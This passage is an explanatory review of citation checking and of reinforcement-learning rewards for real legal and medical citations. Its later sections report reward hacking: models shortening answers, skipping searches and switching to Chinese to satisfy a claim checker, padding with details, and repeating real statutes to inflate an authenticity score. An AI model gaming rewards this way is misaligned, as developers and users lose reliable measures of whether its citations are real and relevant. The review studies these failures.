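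Westlaw and Lexis would close most of the gap. Unlike CourtListener, they also offer citators, which trace later decisions and warn when a court has overruled a case. But Liu and colleagues put the price at up to $100 per query, so the 10,000 lookups that a small training run might need would cost up to a million dollars. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that even the commercial databases lack some opinions. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly every judgment since 2001. One tribunal there remarked that checking a citation takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

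Statutes are the easiest to look up. Vaquill AI's *Free AI Legal Research Tool* lists two free sources of US federal statutes, the government site govinfo and Cornell's Legal Information Institute. A match proves less than it does for a case, because a wrongly guessed section number often belongs to a real section. The program also needs the version of the statute in force on the relevant date.

#### Error rates in law

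The most detailed published error rates for checking case citations come from Liu and colleagues. They took 1,000 excerpts from the appeal briefs and altered citations, quotations or statements of law in half of them. They added 300 case summaries written by language models, most of them wrong, and tested several AI agents on 390 of these items. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. A few of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, since the agents also found more than ten typing errors by the lawyers who wrote the briefs.

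These rates cover every kind of error. All but the weakest agent found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. But the nonexistent cases were easier to detect than those in real filings. Liu and colleagues gave them series of reports that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", while Feldman's invented cases used real series. The test therefore does not show how often the agents would accept realistic inventions.

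Wrong pincites were the hardest error to find, and GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of them. One reason is missing data: 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But models also do badly when they have the right page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, a workshop paper, gave models a paragraph from a legal document with the text of the cited page or case, and asked whether the source supported the claim. Some citations were correct. In others, Verma had substituted a different case or a different page of the same case. These are some of the results for court opinions:

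| Model | Unrelated case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The models tended to accept a page if it covered the same topic as the claim. When instructed to verify the claim against the cited page, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but they also flagged more correct citations. The labels are also imperfect. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Even so, these results suggest that a verifier that checks whether a citation supports the claim would make many more mistakes than one that checks only whether the case exists.

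### Checking answers instead of training

If a program can identify invented references, developers could run it on every answer before the user sees it and delete or replace the references that fail. This works with any model and requires no training. A person can review doubtful cases, and the check improves as soon as an index adds records, whereas a model trained with the verifier keeps whatever it learned from the verifier's mistakes.

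#### Cost

References to papers can be checked quickly. Abbonato's tool processes one reference every 0.8 seconds to stay within the indexes' usage limits, so an answer with eight references takes about six seconds. Training needs many more lookups at the outset. Goyal's training set had 1,479 questions, and the model wrote four answers to each, with seven or eight references per answer. Checking these roughly 44,000 references at the same pace would take about ten hours. Goyal sped this up by running searches simultaneously and dropping Semantic Scholar, which had slowed the training without changing any verdict on the 47 test references. Developers do these lookups once, whereas a check at answer time repeats them for every user. The two approaches need the same number of lookups at about 5,900 answers, but the break-even point is much higher when the computation for the training itself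 is included.

Checking more than whether a citation exists takes longer. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, which typically contained two case citations, and reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief they collected cites over 1,000 cases. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. The median manuscript, with 39 references, took 11 minutes, which is acceptable for a peer reviewer but too slow for a chatbot's reply.

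#### Coverage

Checks during training and checks at answer time have the same gaps in their indexes, and the gaps are large for full texts. Mocan and colleagues obtained the full text of 57.6% of 992 references, but only 35% of those in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere. In a test on eight manuscripts, the tool's verdict agreed with a human annotator's 71% of the time. When they disagreed, the tool was most often too cautious, rating a claim as partially supported when the annotator considered it fully supported.

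Their existence check sorts references into validated, suspicious and unvalidatable, instead of just pass and fail. A suspicious reference contradicts a record, while an unvalidatable one (an unpublished manuscript, for example) may simply be missing from the indexes. A training reward could copy this by penalizing suspicious references and scoring unvalidatable ones as neutral, which would reduce the harm from gaps in the indexes. However, the model might then learn to cite sources that nobody can check.

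#### What remains of the answer

Deletion works well if the model invents few references, but not if it invents most of them. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Goyal's experiment gave 7.2 references per answer to medical questions, and 85.5% of them failed the check. Deletion would leave about one reference per answer. The sentences that cited the deleted references would remain without support, and some may be false. Deleting those sentences too might leave very little of the answer.

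Replacing a bad reference can do more harm than deleting it. In the earlier example, the closest record to the invented paper on gluten is the real paper on FODMAPs. An automatic repair would insert the real title and leave the claim about gluten in place, so the claim would cite a real paper that doesn't support it. Lee (2026) warns in *citecheck* that a plausible but incorrect match can damage a manuscript without anyone noticing. Lee's repair tool therefore proposes corrections separately and blocks replacements it classifies as unsafe. The tool has passed its software tests, but Lee has not yet measured its accuracy on a large set of references.

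A third option is retrieval, in which the system searches for sources first and the model writes its answer from them. This makes the claim more likely to match its source. Retrieval nearly eliminated invented statutes in the Thai test but worked less well in the earlier evaluation of commercial legal research products. National Law Review's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI*, a press release for a product that checks citations after the answer is written, cites Stanford research in which specialized legal tools failed on 17% of queries. No comparable test of current commercial tools has measured how far the rate has fallen since.

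Goyal prefers training because retrieval needs a search index for every answer, uses more time and computing power, and can give the model web pages with false information. False information is mainly a problem with open web search and hardly affects a closed collection of statutes or court decisions. For such a collection, retrieval is probably the better choice if the collection is complete.

#### What training could add

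Training could help mainly by improving the first draft. Goyal hypothesizes that models have memorized many correct references but have no incentive to produce them instead of convincing inventions. If so, a reward could increase the number of references that pass the check. In the experiment, training against the verifier raised that number from about 1.1 to 1.8 per answer. However, using a larger model reduced fabrication more than training did. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, without this training, fabricated 68.5% of its references, compared with 76.7% for the small model after training.

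Training can also change parts of the answer that a filter cannot easily fix. With a suitable reward, a model could learn to search again when the first search fails, to weaken a claim it cannot support, or to write that it has no source to cite. Training also helps people who run a model offline or without access to a legal database.

Developers can check citations both during training and in finished answers, but they should not use the same verifier for both. Training removes the fabrications that the verifier detects, so those that remain will increasingly be ones it misses, such as near copies of real titles. The same verifier would also miss these in finished answers. The second check needs a different index or a stricter matching rule, and so does a fair test of whether training worked.

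## Rewarding real references in medical answers

Goyal used such a lookup as a training reward. This may be the first experiment to reward a model directly for citing papers that exist. The work is a student's report for a Stanford course and has not been peer reviewed. Goyal mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for comparison. Neither model had a search tool, so every real reference had to come from memory.

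The training questions came from COVID-QA, a collection of questions about covid-19. Goyal removed those answerable with a yes or no, a date or a single statistic, since those answers don't need references, and kept 1,479. For the test, Goyal used 40 questions from MedAESQA, a medical collection that also covers other subjects, such as irritable bowel syndrome. Each checkpoint answered every test question four times, giving 160 answers per checkpoint.

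### The reward

The reward for an answer is:

R = (valid − 2 × invalid) / N − 0.1 × k / |S|

N is the number of references, "valid" and "invalid" are the numbers of references that pass and fail the check, |S| is the number of sentences, and k is the number of sentences without a citation. An answer that cites nothing gets −1. If a share p of the references is real, the first term equals 3p − 2, so it is positive only when p is more than two thirds.

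Suppose the model writes four answers to one question, and ignore the small deduction for uncited sentences. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as follows:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 references, all fabricated | −2 | −1.43 |
| 8 references, 2 real | −1.25 | −0.17 |
| 9 references, 5 real | −0.33 | +1.36 |
| No references | −1 | +0.24 |

The mean is about −1.15 and the standard deviation about 0.60. Training pushes hardest towards the answer with five real references and away from the one whose references are all fabricated. But it also makes the answer without references more likely and the answer with two real papers less likely.

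Goyal gave answers without citations a reward of −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing. That penalty is too small for a model this weak. If p is the share of references that are real, citing earns more than not citing only when 3p − 2 is greater than −1, so more than a third of the references must be real. The share was 14.5% in the untrained model and 23.3% in the best trained version. The mean reward rose from −1.56 to −1.31, so a model that never cited anything would have outscored every version Goyal trained.

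The model did not learn this exploit, and the average number of references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7. This is probably because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and the model seldom left out all references. It might have learned the exploit in a longer run or one with larger groups. Lowering the floor below −2 would remove the exploit, but then a list of invented papers would score higher than no list.

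The reward also depends on the share of real references, not their number. A ten-sentence answer that cites one famous paper once gets 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. An answer with a reference in every sentence, nine of them real and one false, gets only 0.7. Padding five invented papers with five famous ones raises the reward from −2 to −0.5, although the invented papers are still there.

### What training changed

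The share of fabricated references fell quickly and then levelled off:

| Training step | Fabricated references | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.5% | −1.56 |
| 250 | 81.6% | −1.46 |
| 500 | 81.0% | −1.46 |
| 750 | 76.7% | −1.31 |
| 1,000, with shrinking updates | 79.2% | −1.36 |
| 1,000, with updates of constant size | 77.8% | −1.33 |
| 1,250, constant | 79.2% | −1.38 |
| 1,479, constant | 79.7% | −1.41 |

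By step 750, the number of verified references in the 160 answers had risen 71%, from 168 for the untrained model to 287. The averages per answer imply that fabricated references fell only slightly, from about 990 to about 945, so the trained model's answers still contained about six invented papers each, on average. The untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama still did better, at 68.5%.

Training improved the worst answers most. The share of answers with no real references fell from 39% to 28%, while the share with a positive reward rose only from 1.9% to 2.5%. The reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions, with the largest gain on one about the symptoms and treatment of irritable bowel syndrome. On that question, the untrained model's best answer had two verified references out of eight, and the trained model's best had five out of nine, starting with a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.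 Across all answers, mentions of that journal rose from 68 to 89. Goyal attributes this to the model shifting towards much-discussed papers, which had appeared often in its initial training data and which it could recall correctly.

The share of references with a DOI also fell, from 54% to 14%. Goyal reads this as greater care, because an invented DOI may lead to a different paper. But the verifier fails a reference whose DOI belongs to a different title, even when the cited paper exists, and may pass the same reference without the DOI. The model could therefore gain verified references by leaving out DOIs, without recalling any more real papers. About 625 of the untrained model's references had a DOI. If one in ten of those named a real paper with the wrong DOI, leaving out the DOIs would account for about half of the 119 additional verified references. Goyal could measure this effect by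 deleting the DOIs from the untrained model's answers and checking the references again.

### How solid the improvement is

Goyal reports a z-score of 4.2 for the gain in reward, which means that a difference this large would arise by luck less than once in 10,000 times. That calculation treats the 160 answers as independent, but the four answers to each question tend to succeed or fail together. A cruder test counts each question once. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time, so some improvement on these questions is very likely.

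The size of the fall is less certain. Goyal chose the step 750 checkpoint because it scored best on the 40 test questions, and the best of several noisy scores usually overstates performance. The other six trained checkpoints average about 80% fabricated references, a fall of just under 6 percentage points instead of 8.8. Goyal also trained each model from only one random starting point (a seed), and another run might have ended higher or lower.

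The peak at step 750 may be noise, since the drop to step 1,000 is well within the margin of error. Goyal argues that the peak is robust because it appeared in both models and with both ways of setting the update size. However, the run with constant-size updates started from the earlier run's step-750 checkpoint, so it shares that peak. The only separate evidence comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, which also peaked at step 750 and had fallen back near its starting level by step 1,250.

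Goyal favours accumulated drift among several possible causes of the decline. In this account, after enough updates the model moves so far from its starting point that it loses some of its memory of real papers. The usual KL penalty should limit such drift, but the published settings omit its weight. Goyal did find evidence against two other causes. The trained model hedged about as often as before, with roughly four phrases such as "may" or "suggests" per 1,000 characters, and the rewards within a group did not become more alike.

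The experiment also lacks a comparison with a better prompt. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a small model that judges whether an article supports a medical claim, and uses it to compare answers written under different citation instructions. The requested format strongly affected whether the citations were valid. Telling the model to leave out DOIs and cite only well-known papers might reproduce part of Goyal's gain without any training.

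### The audit for reward hacking

Goyal checked the best checkpoint for several ways of raising the reward without improving the citations, and found little sign of them. The five most common references made up 1.6% of citations both before and after training, and none appeared under five or more questions, so the model was not reusing a few safe papers everywhere. About 10% of references were duplicates within an answer, about the same as before training. The numbers in the text matched the reference lists, and no sentence carried four or more citations.

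Goyal puts more weight on the answers with a positive reward. In the untrained model these averaged 2.5 references, so they had scored well by citing little. At step 750 they averaged 7.5, close to the overall figure, which Goyal takes as proof that the model now earned its reward by citing real papers. But these answers made up only 1.9% and 2.5% of 160, or about three and four answers, which is too few to settle the matter.

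The first set of checks is more convincing. Together with the steady number of references, it makes crude exploits unlikely. None of the checks covers the missing DOIs or near copies of real titles that the verifier accepts by mistake.

### Real papers on the wrong subject

The reward measures whether cited papers exist, but not whether they are relevant. When asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on exactly that, in healthy volunteers. The trained model instead cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which this report calls unsupportive citations. Goyal attributes this to the lack of a reward for relevance. That can't fully explain the result, because this question also had the largest fall in reward of all 40. Since relevance doesn't affect the reward, the trained model must also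 have cited a smaller share of verifiable papers on this question. When a subject has few famous papers, the shift towards citing them seems to make citations both less relevant and less often verifiable.

One remedy is to reward the model for choosing a particular paper. *ATTRICITE* (2026) does this for scientific passages in general, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The model reads a passage with its citation removed, has five actions to search for and inspect papers, and must then select one of the papers it retrieved from Semantic Scholar, so it cannot name a paper outside that index. GRPO compares eight attempts at each passage, with a reward for finding the paper that the original author cited. This reward is stricter than checking that a paper exists, but it penalizes the model for choosing a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

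*Cite What You Explore* (2026) ties the reward to how useful the evidence is. Its model makes predictions about patients and cites facts from a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The reward has three parts. The first measures how much the evidence reduces the model's prediction error. The second subtracts a penalty for searching. The third is 1 if the model cites at least one fact and every cited fact passes a set of checks, including a minimum score and a record of the fact's source. A real but useless fact can pass these checks, but it adds nothing to the first part, and the search penalty still applies.

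Real sources can also make an answer worse. In *Not All Citations Are Equal*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 medical and scientific exam questions with and without web search results. On the harder tests, it answered 68.1% correctly from memory and 64.2% with the search results. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a reward that favours sources cited in correct answers, especially those the model cites with little uncertainty about the next token. Its average accuracy on four tests was 59.9%, compared with 58.7% after ordinary GRPO. The gain is small, and they did not measure whether the cited pages supported the claims.

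### Rewarding support for each claim

The largest reported improvement comes from a reward that checks whether cited sources support the claims. In the preprint *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that searches clinical guidelines, a knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts, then writes a list of claims, each with a numbered citation to a search result, and a final answer. They give the example of a model that recommends the right heart drug but states from memory that it reduces events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. The answer is correct and the source exists, so neither a reward for accuracy nor looking up the source would catch the error.

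Their reward uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text supports another. It scores each claim against the sources cited for it and keeps the highest probability. If every claim exceeds a threshold, the faithfulness score is the average, and if any claim falls short, it is a fixed penalty. The total is:

R = accuracy × gate + λ₂ × retrieval + λ₃ × faithfulness + λ₄ × conciseness

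The gate is 1 when the faithfulness score is positive and 0 otherwise. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim therefore gets no credit for being correct. The retrieval term rewards searches that return relevant text. The conciseness term subtracts from the reward for every search, because the model could otherwise collect sources until one happened to support the claim.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the model on 800 questions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. After SFT, 16.5% of claims had no citation or one that did not support them. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6% but nearly doubled the share of such claims, to 31.8%. With the full reward, the share was 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. The accuracy figures are averages over three seeds. Chen and colleagues call all of these claims "citation fabrication",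 but the problem they measured is missing or unsupportive citations. Their 4.7% and Goyal's 76.7% measure different failures.

This is good evidence that a reward for correct answers alone can damage citations, and it is more direct than Li and Ng's because the three versions share one base model and one set of sources. The gain also doesn't seem to come from making fewer and safer claims. Doctors had listed the claims that a good answer to each question should contain, and a score for how well the model's claims matched those lists rose from 58.7 to 82.6. However, an empty list of claims incurs the same penalty as a false one, so a model that finds no evidence isn't rewarded for saying so. *MedTrust-RAG* (2025) describes a medical system that instead reports when the retrieved documents are insufficient.

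Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for diagnosis in *EvidenceRL*. Their models read the records of intensive care patients with heart disease and proposed five diagnoses with reasons. An NLI model compared the reasons with each section of the record, and the grounding score was the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. The reward gave this score twice as much weight as the correctness of the diagnoses. The researchers trained the models on 3,700 cases and tested them on 1,000.

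For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the accuracy score for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5 and the grounding score from 47.6 to 78.2. SFT alone had raised accuracy to 49.1 but lowered grounding to 36.5, so the reward improved grounding more than accuracy. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

Two features of the design probably make these results look better than they are. Tamo and colleagues measured grounding with the same kind of NLI score they had trained on, whereas Chen and colleagues used a different judge for the test. The grounding score also keeps only the strongest signal from the record. If one section supports the reasons with +0.8 and another contradicts them with −0.7, the result is +0.8.

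A single reward can check both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses such a reward for long research answers on any subject. Part of the reward is the share of cited source numbers that match a stored text. A language model judge also gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points, depending on whether the cited texts support it fully, partly or not at all. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. Goyal's reward, by contrast, deducts for every uncited sentence, including plain advice such as seeing a doctor if the symptoms persist.

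### When models learn to satisfy the checker

A checker that judges whether claims are supported is itself a model, and it makes a poor training target if its verdicts are too uniform or if favorable ones are too easy to earn. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with search on 1,513 medical questions, using four different checkers in turn. They multiplied the reward for a good answer by 1 + φ, where φ is the average of the verdicts on the answer's claims, each weighted by the checker's confidence. A verdict counts as +1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one.

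One checker, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, labelled at least 97% of claims neutral. That kept φ near zero, so the check had almost no influence on training. Much of the problem came from the system cutting the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, which left a sentence or two. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims labelled as supported from 0% to 35.7%.

A stronger checker, GPT-4o-mini, gave a usable signal, but the model exploited it in stages. Its answers first shrank from an average of 394 characters to 130, since shorter answers make fewer claims that the checker can contradict. Ji and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers, which brought the average back up to 216. The model then stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A bonus for searching fixed that but shortened the answers again, to 141 characters. When they also limited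 the number of searches, the model began to answer in Chinese, which the checker's English instructions did not cover. Requiring English in the prompt stopped this. The basic reward probably encouraged short answers too, because its length score reached its maximum at 80 characters.

Ji and colleagues recommend a more moderate checker, a small classifier trained on clinical sentence pairs, which accepted 54.0% of claims. The model trained with it scored 0.600 for similarity to doctors' reference answers, slightly above the 0.591 of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini. Each result comes from a single seed, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be noise. The model trained with the nearly useless checker scored 0.599, up from 0.538 before training, so most of the improvement in answer quality came from other parts of the setup. Ji and colleagues mainly credit better formatting. GPT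 rated 80.1% of the claims from the model trained with the nearly useless checker as supported, not far below the 86.1% for the model trained with GPT as its checker.

Commercial developers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training at the Chinese company Alibaba that combines many rewards. Authoritative citations count as formatting, along with tables and highlighting. To check correctness, a separate program splits the answer into individual claims and searches for evidence on each.

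*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on another Chinese medical model, also describes a reward that checks claims by searching medical sources. It addresses a side effect of the previous model's training, which scored answers against lists of desirable points. Once the model had covered the common points, it added rarer clinical details to score higher, and more of these were false. A model can reduce a simple penalty on the share of false claims by writing less or by adding easy true statements. If two of ten claims are false, adding 30 trivial facts lowers the share from 20% to 5%.

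The Baichuan team tries to prevent padding by merging claims with the same meaning and weighting each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. Merging should stop simple repetition. The weights probably do little against padding with different facts, because a trivial fact in its own sentence matches that sentence almost perfectly and so gets nearly full weight. To prevent overcautious answers, the team applies the penalty for false claims only to answers that already score well on the medical task. At a task score of 0.75 (out of 1), less than 1% of the penalty applies, so false claims in weak answers go almost unpunished. At 0.95, more than 99% applies.

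The finished model had a hallucination rate of 3.5% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. This was the lowest rate among the models compared. The team measured it with a stricter version of the checker used in training, so the figure leaves out any errors that both versions miss. The stricter version runs a new search for each claim. During training, the system skipped about 85% of the searches by reusing earlier verdicts for identical or similar claims, and the team acknowledges that it could treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in the dose of a drug.

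## Rewarding legal citations checked against statutes and supplied texts

A program can check a citation to a statute without using another model as a grader, because every provision has an official name, number and text. Researchers have built two kinds of check into training. A supplied-text check passes a citation if the provision was among the texts supplied with the question. A database check passes it if the provision is in a collection of statutes.

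Suppose a search tool gives the model ten sections of Thai commercial law, and the model cites an eleventh from memory. That section may be real, and may even answer the question, but it fails the supplied-text check. A check against a statute database would pass it, as it would any other real section, even an irrelevant one. The supplied-text check takes less computation and isn't affected by gaps in a database, because the program only compares the citation with a short list. But unless everything on that list is genuine, passing the check doesn't prove that the provision exists. Neither check proves that the provision supports the answer.

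### Citing only the supplied sections

The group behind *NitiBench+* had tried a supplied-text check a year earlier. In a preprint, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, scored each answer in three stages:

1. The answer gets 1 point if it puts its reasoning, conclusion and citations between the required tags, and 0 otherwise.
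2. If the format is right, the answer gets another 0.5 points when every section it cites was among those supplied.
3. If it passes both tests, it gets up to 1 point for how well the cited sections match the correct ones.

The last score is called F1. It combines precision, the share of the cited sections that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct sections that the answer cites:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

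Suppose two of the ten supplied sections are correct, and the model cites three, one of them correct. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.4 and the total reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the model cited all ten, recall would be perfect but F1 would fall to 0.33, so citing the whole list doesn't raise the reward.

Because each stage depends on the one before, a single citation from outside the list can lower the score by far more than 0.5 points. An answer that cites both correct sections and nothing else scores 2.5. If it adds one section from memory, it scores 1, whether or not that section exists. An answer that cites only wrong sections from the list scores 1.5. Training therefore rewards citing only wrong sections from the list more than citing both correct sections and one from outside it. This is reasonable only if the search tool rarely misses a relevant section.

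The answer's text earned a separate reward, based either on its similarity to a reference answer or on a judging model's assessment. Training with the similarity reward took 104 hours on one graphics processor and cost an estimated $85, and the citation check added almost nothing to either figure.

#### Results on commercial law

The researchers trained three models with 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B and two related models, Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5, that other developers had trained further on Thai text. For each question, a search program retrieved ten sections, and the model wrote ten answers for GRPO to compare. The controls were the original models and versions trained on the same training set with SFT.

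Each model then answered the questions of NitiBench-CCL, a test on Thai corporate and commercial law, three times. These are the average F1 scores for its citations:

| Model | Original | After SFT | After GRPO, similarity reward | After GRPO, judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.410 | 0.569 | 0.715 | 0.680 |
| Typhoon2 | 0.360 | 0.574 | 0.683 | 0.651 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.430 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.720 |

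GRPO beat SFT by 0.08 to 0.16 in every comparison, although both methods drew on the same correct sections. The trained models also came much closer than before to 0.922, which the researchers give as the ceiling for this search program. The best of them roughly matched GPT-4o (0.714) and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.595). However, those two models date from 2024, and they still wrote better answers. GPT-4o scored 0.852 on coverage of the reference answer, compared with 0.774 for the best trained model.

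The abstract presents these gains favorably. Its "up to 90%" is Typhoon2's relative improvement, from 0.360 to 0.683. It also reports a 31% gain over instruction tuning in a joint score for citations and answers, but in the results, 31% is Typhoon2's gain over the original model, and the gain over instruction tuning is about 14%.

Most of the improvement in citations came from the citation reward. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the reward for the answer's text, OpenThaiGPT1.5's citation score still rose from 0.430 to 0.670. But its answers covered slightly less of the reference answer than the original model's did, and agreed with it slightly less often. A model can evidently learn to cite the right sections without getting better at using them.

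The order of the output also mattered. F1 fell from 0.702 in the standard format, which put citations after the answer, to 0.655 when the model had to list them first. The researchers suggest that writing the answer first may help the model consolidate what it needs to cite. The model may instead choose sections to fit an answer it has already written.

The study does not show how much fabrication fell, because F1 counts a section from outside the list and a wrong section from inside it as the same error, and the results do not separate the two. The effect of the 0.5 points for staying within the list is also unclear, because every run included them. The study is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to choose among supplied sections, but only indirect evidence that the model invents fewer sections. Results varied by at most 0.007 across repeated tests, but these all used the same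 trained model, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs. The gains were uneven on a harder test about tax rulings.

### Choosing training pairs with a statute check

Without supplied texts, the model has to recall the statute, and results are much worse. In the peer-reviewed conference paper *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025), Hu, Gan and colleagues used a statute check to train two open-weight models on Chinese law. They counted a cited statute as correct only if its name, number and content all matched the real provision. Three lawyers reviewed 100 answers, and the automatic check matched their majority verdict on 98.

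Training began with SFT on about 16,000 questions. GPT-4-turbo wrote the example answers, but it invents statutes too. For more than half of the questions, a program therefore found the real provision closest to each one GPT-4-turbo had cited, and GPT-4-turbo revised its answer using those provisions. For the rest, the researchers started from a real provision and had GPT-4-turbo write a question and answer about it.

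The model then went through three rounds of preference training with HIPO, the researchers' variant of DPO. Unlike in basic DPO, the model answers the training questions again in each round to create new pairs. Training pairs each new answer with the corrected example and treats the example as the better one. A question drops out once the statutes the model cites pass the check and its answer is close enough in meaning to the example. The statute check thus helps select what the model trains on next, instead of scoring answers directly.

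On 1,988 test questions, the share of cited statutes that were correct rose as follows:

| Model | Original | After SFT | After SFT and ordinary DPO | After SFT and HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 6.5% | 26.9% | 28.7% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.5% | 24.2% | 24.7% | 27.4% |

Filtering the questions with the check seems to have helped GLM4. Without the filter, the share was about ten points lower, at 28.5%. Qwen2 gained less, and another preference method without the filter did slightly better, at 28.5%. SFT accounts for most of the improvement in both models. This would be expected if the models mainly lack knowledge, because the SFT examples contain the text of the statutes.

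Even the best model got more than 60% of its statutes wrong, and GPT-4o got only 16.0% right. A statute with the correct name and number but faulty content counts as an error, so the share of statutes that do not exist must be lower than the error rate. The researchers also compared their models with others that had a search tool, but only on how closely the answers resembled the reference answers. They did not measure whether search reduced the number of false statutes, as it did in the Thai test of 2026.

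### Rewarding authentic statutes directly

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned this measure into a reward in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, a later preprint with the same first author. They first trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on 2.73 million examples drawn from Chinese judicial documents. They then applied reinforcement learning, combining a main reward based on task scores such as accuracy with six auxiliary signals. Three of these signals cover layout and citation format. A judging model scores two others, for style and for whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. The remaining signal, S5, measures whether the statutes are authentic.

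To compute S5, a program extracts the name, number and quoted text from each mention of a statute in the model's reasoning. It then finds the official provision whose wording is closest to the quoted text. The mention passes if the quoted text appears word for word in that provision, the number is the same, and the name is the official one or an accepted alias. S5 is the fraction of mentions that pass. An answer that cites no statutes gets 0.

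This is a better test than looking up the number alone, because the text of a wrongly guessed section will not match the quotation. However, a correct citation fails if the model paraphrases the provision. S5 also does not measure relevance, so an authentic provision on road safety gets full marks in an answer about inheritance.

#### Raising the share by repetition

A more serious weakness is that S5 is a share of all mentions, so a model can raise it by adding real mentions without removing false ones. If an answer mentions four statutes and two are fabricated, S5 is 2/4, or 0.5. If the model then mentions real statutes six more times, S5 rises to 8/10, or 0.8, even though both fabrications remain. With 18 real mentions in total, it would be 0.9. Repeating one real statute raises S5 as much as mentioning different ones.

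Goyal's reward for medical references is also based on a share and has the same weakness. His model did not exploit it, but Qwen3-8B did. To measure this, Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with S5 as the only auxiliary signal. One version used ordinary GRPO and kept S5 on throughout. The other used their own method, lifecycle-aware backtrackable policy optimization (LABPO), which can switch a signal off.

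#### Switching the signal off

LABPO keeps the main reward on throughout and uses one auxiliary signal at a time. At regular intervals it tests the model on a separate set of questions, the development set, and records the best score so far. A signal stays on for at least a fixed number of tests, four in the run the paper describes. After that, it stays on only while the best score has risen by some minimum amount over the last four tests.

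Suppose the minimum is 0.005 and the best score is 0.700 when the signal starts. The next two tests raise it to 0.715 and 0.724, but the following four bring no improvement, so LABPO switches the signal off at the sixth test. It then restores the model and the internal state of the training program to what they were at the second test, and the next signal starts from there. After all the signals have been used, training continues with the main reward alone until progress stops or the planned number of steps is complete.

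The development score measures performance on legal tasks, not S5. A model that raises S5 by repeating statutes therefore cannot keep the signal on, unless its legal answers also improve. These are the results on part of ChJGBench, a set of real Chinese cases:

| Training | Score for applying the right statutes | S5 | Statute mentions per answer | Mentions per distinct correct and relevant statute |
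|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| SFT, then LABPO | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

GRPO nearly maximized the reward but barely changed the legal score. Total mentions and mentions per correct statute both grew about fourfold, so nearly all the extra mentions were repetitions.

Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole rise in S5. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 1.5 mentions per answer failed the check after SFT. If that number had stayed the same while the total rose to 12.46, S5 would have reached about 0.88, not 0.934. The same rough method gives about 0.8 failed mentions per answer after GRPO and 1.0 after LABPO. So the GRPO model, which gamed its reward, may also have produced the fewest false citations per answer. This is uncertain because S5 is computed separately for each answer and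 the researchers do not report the number of failed mentions.

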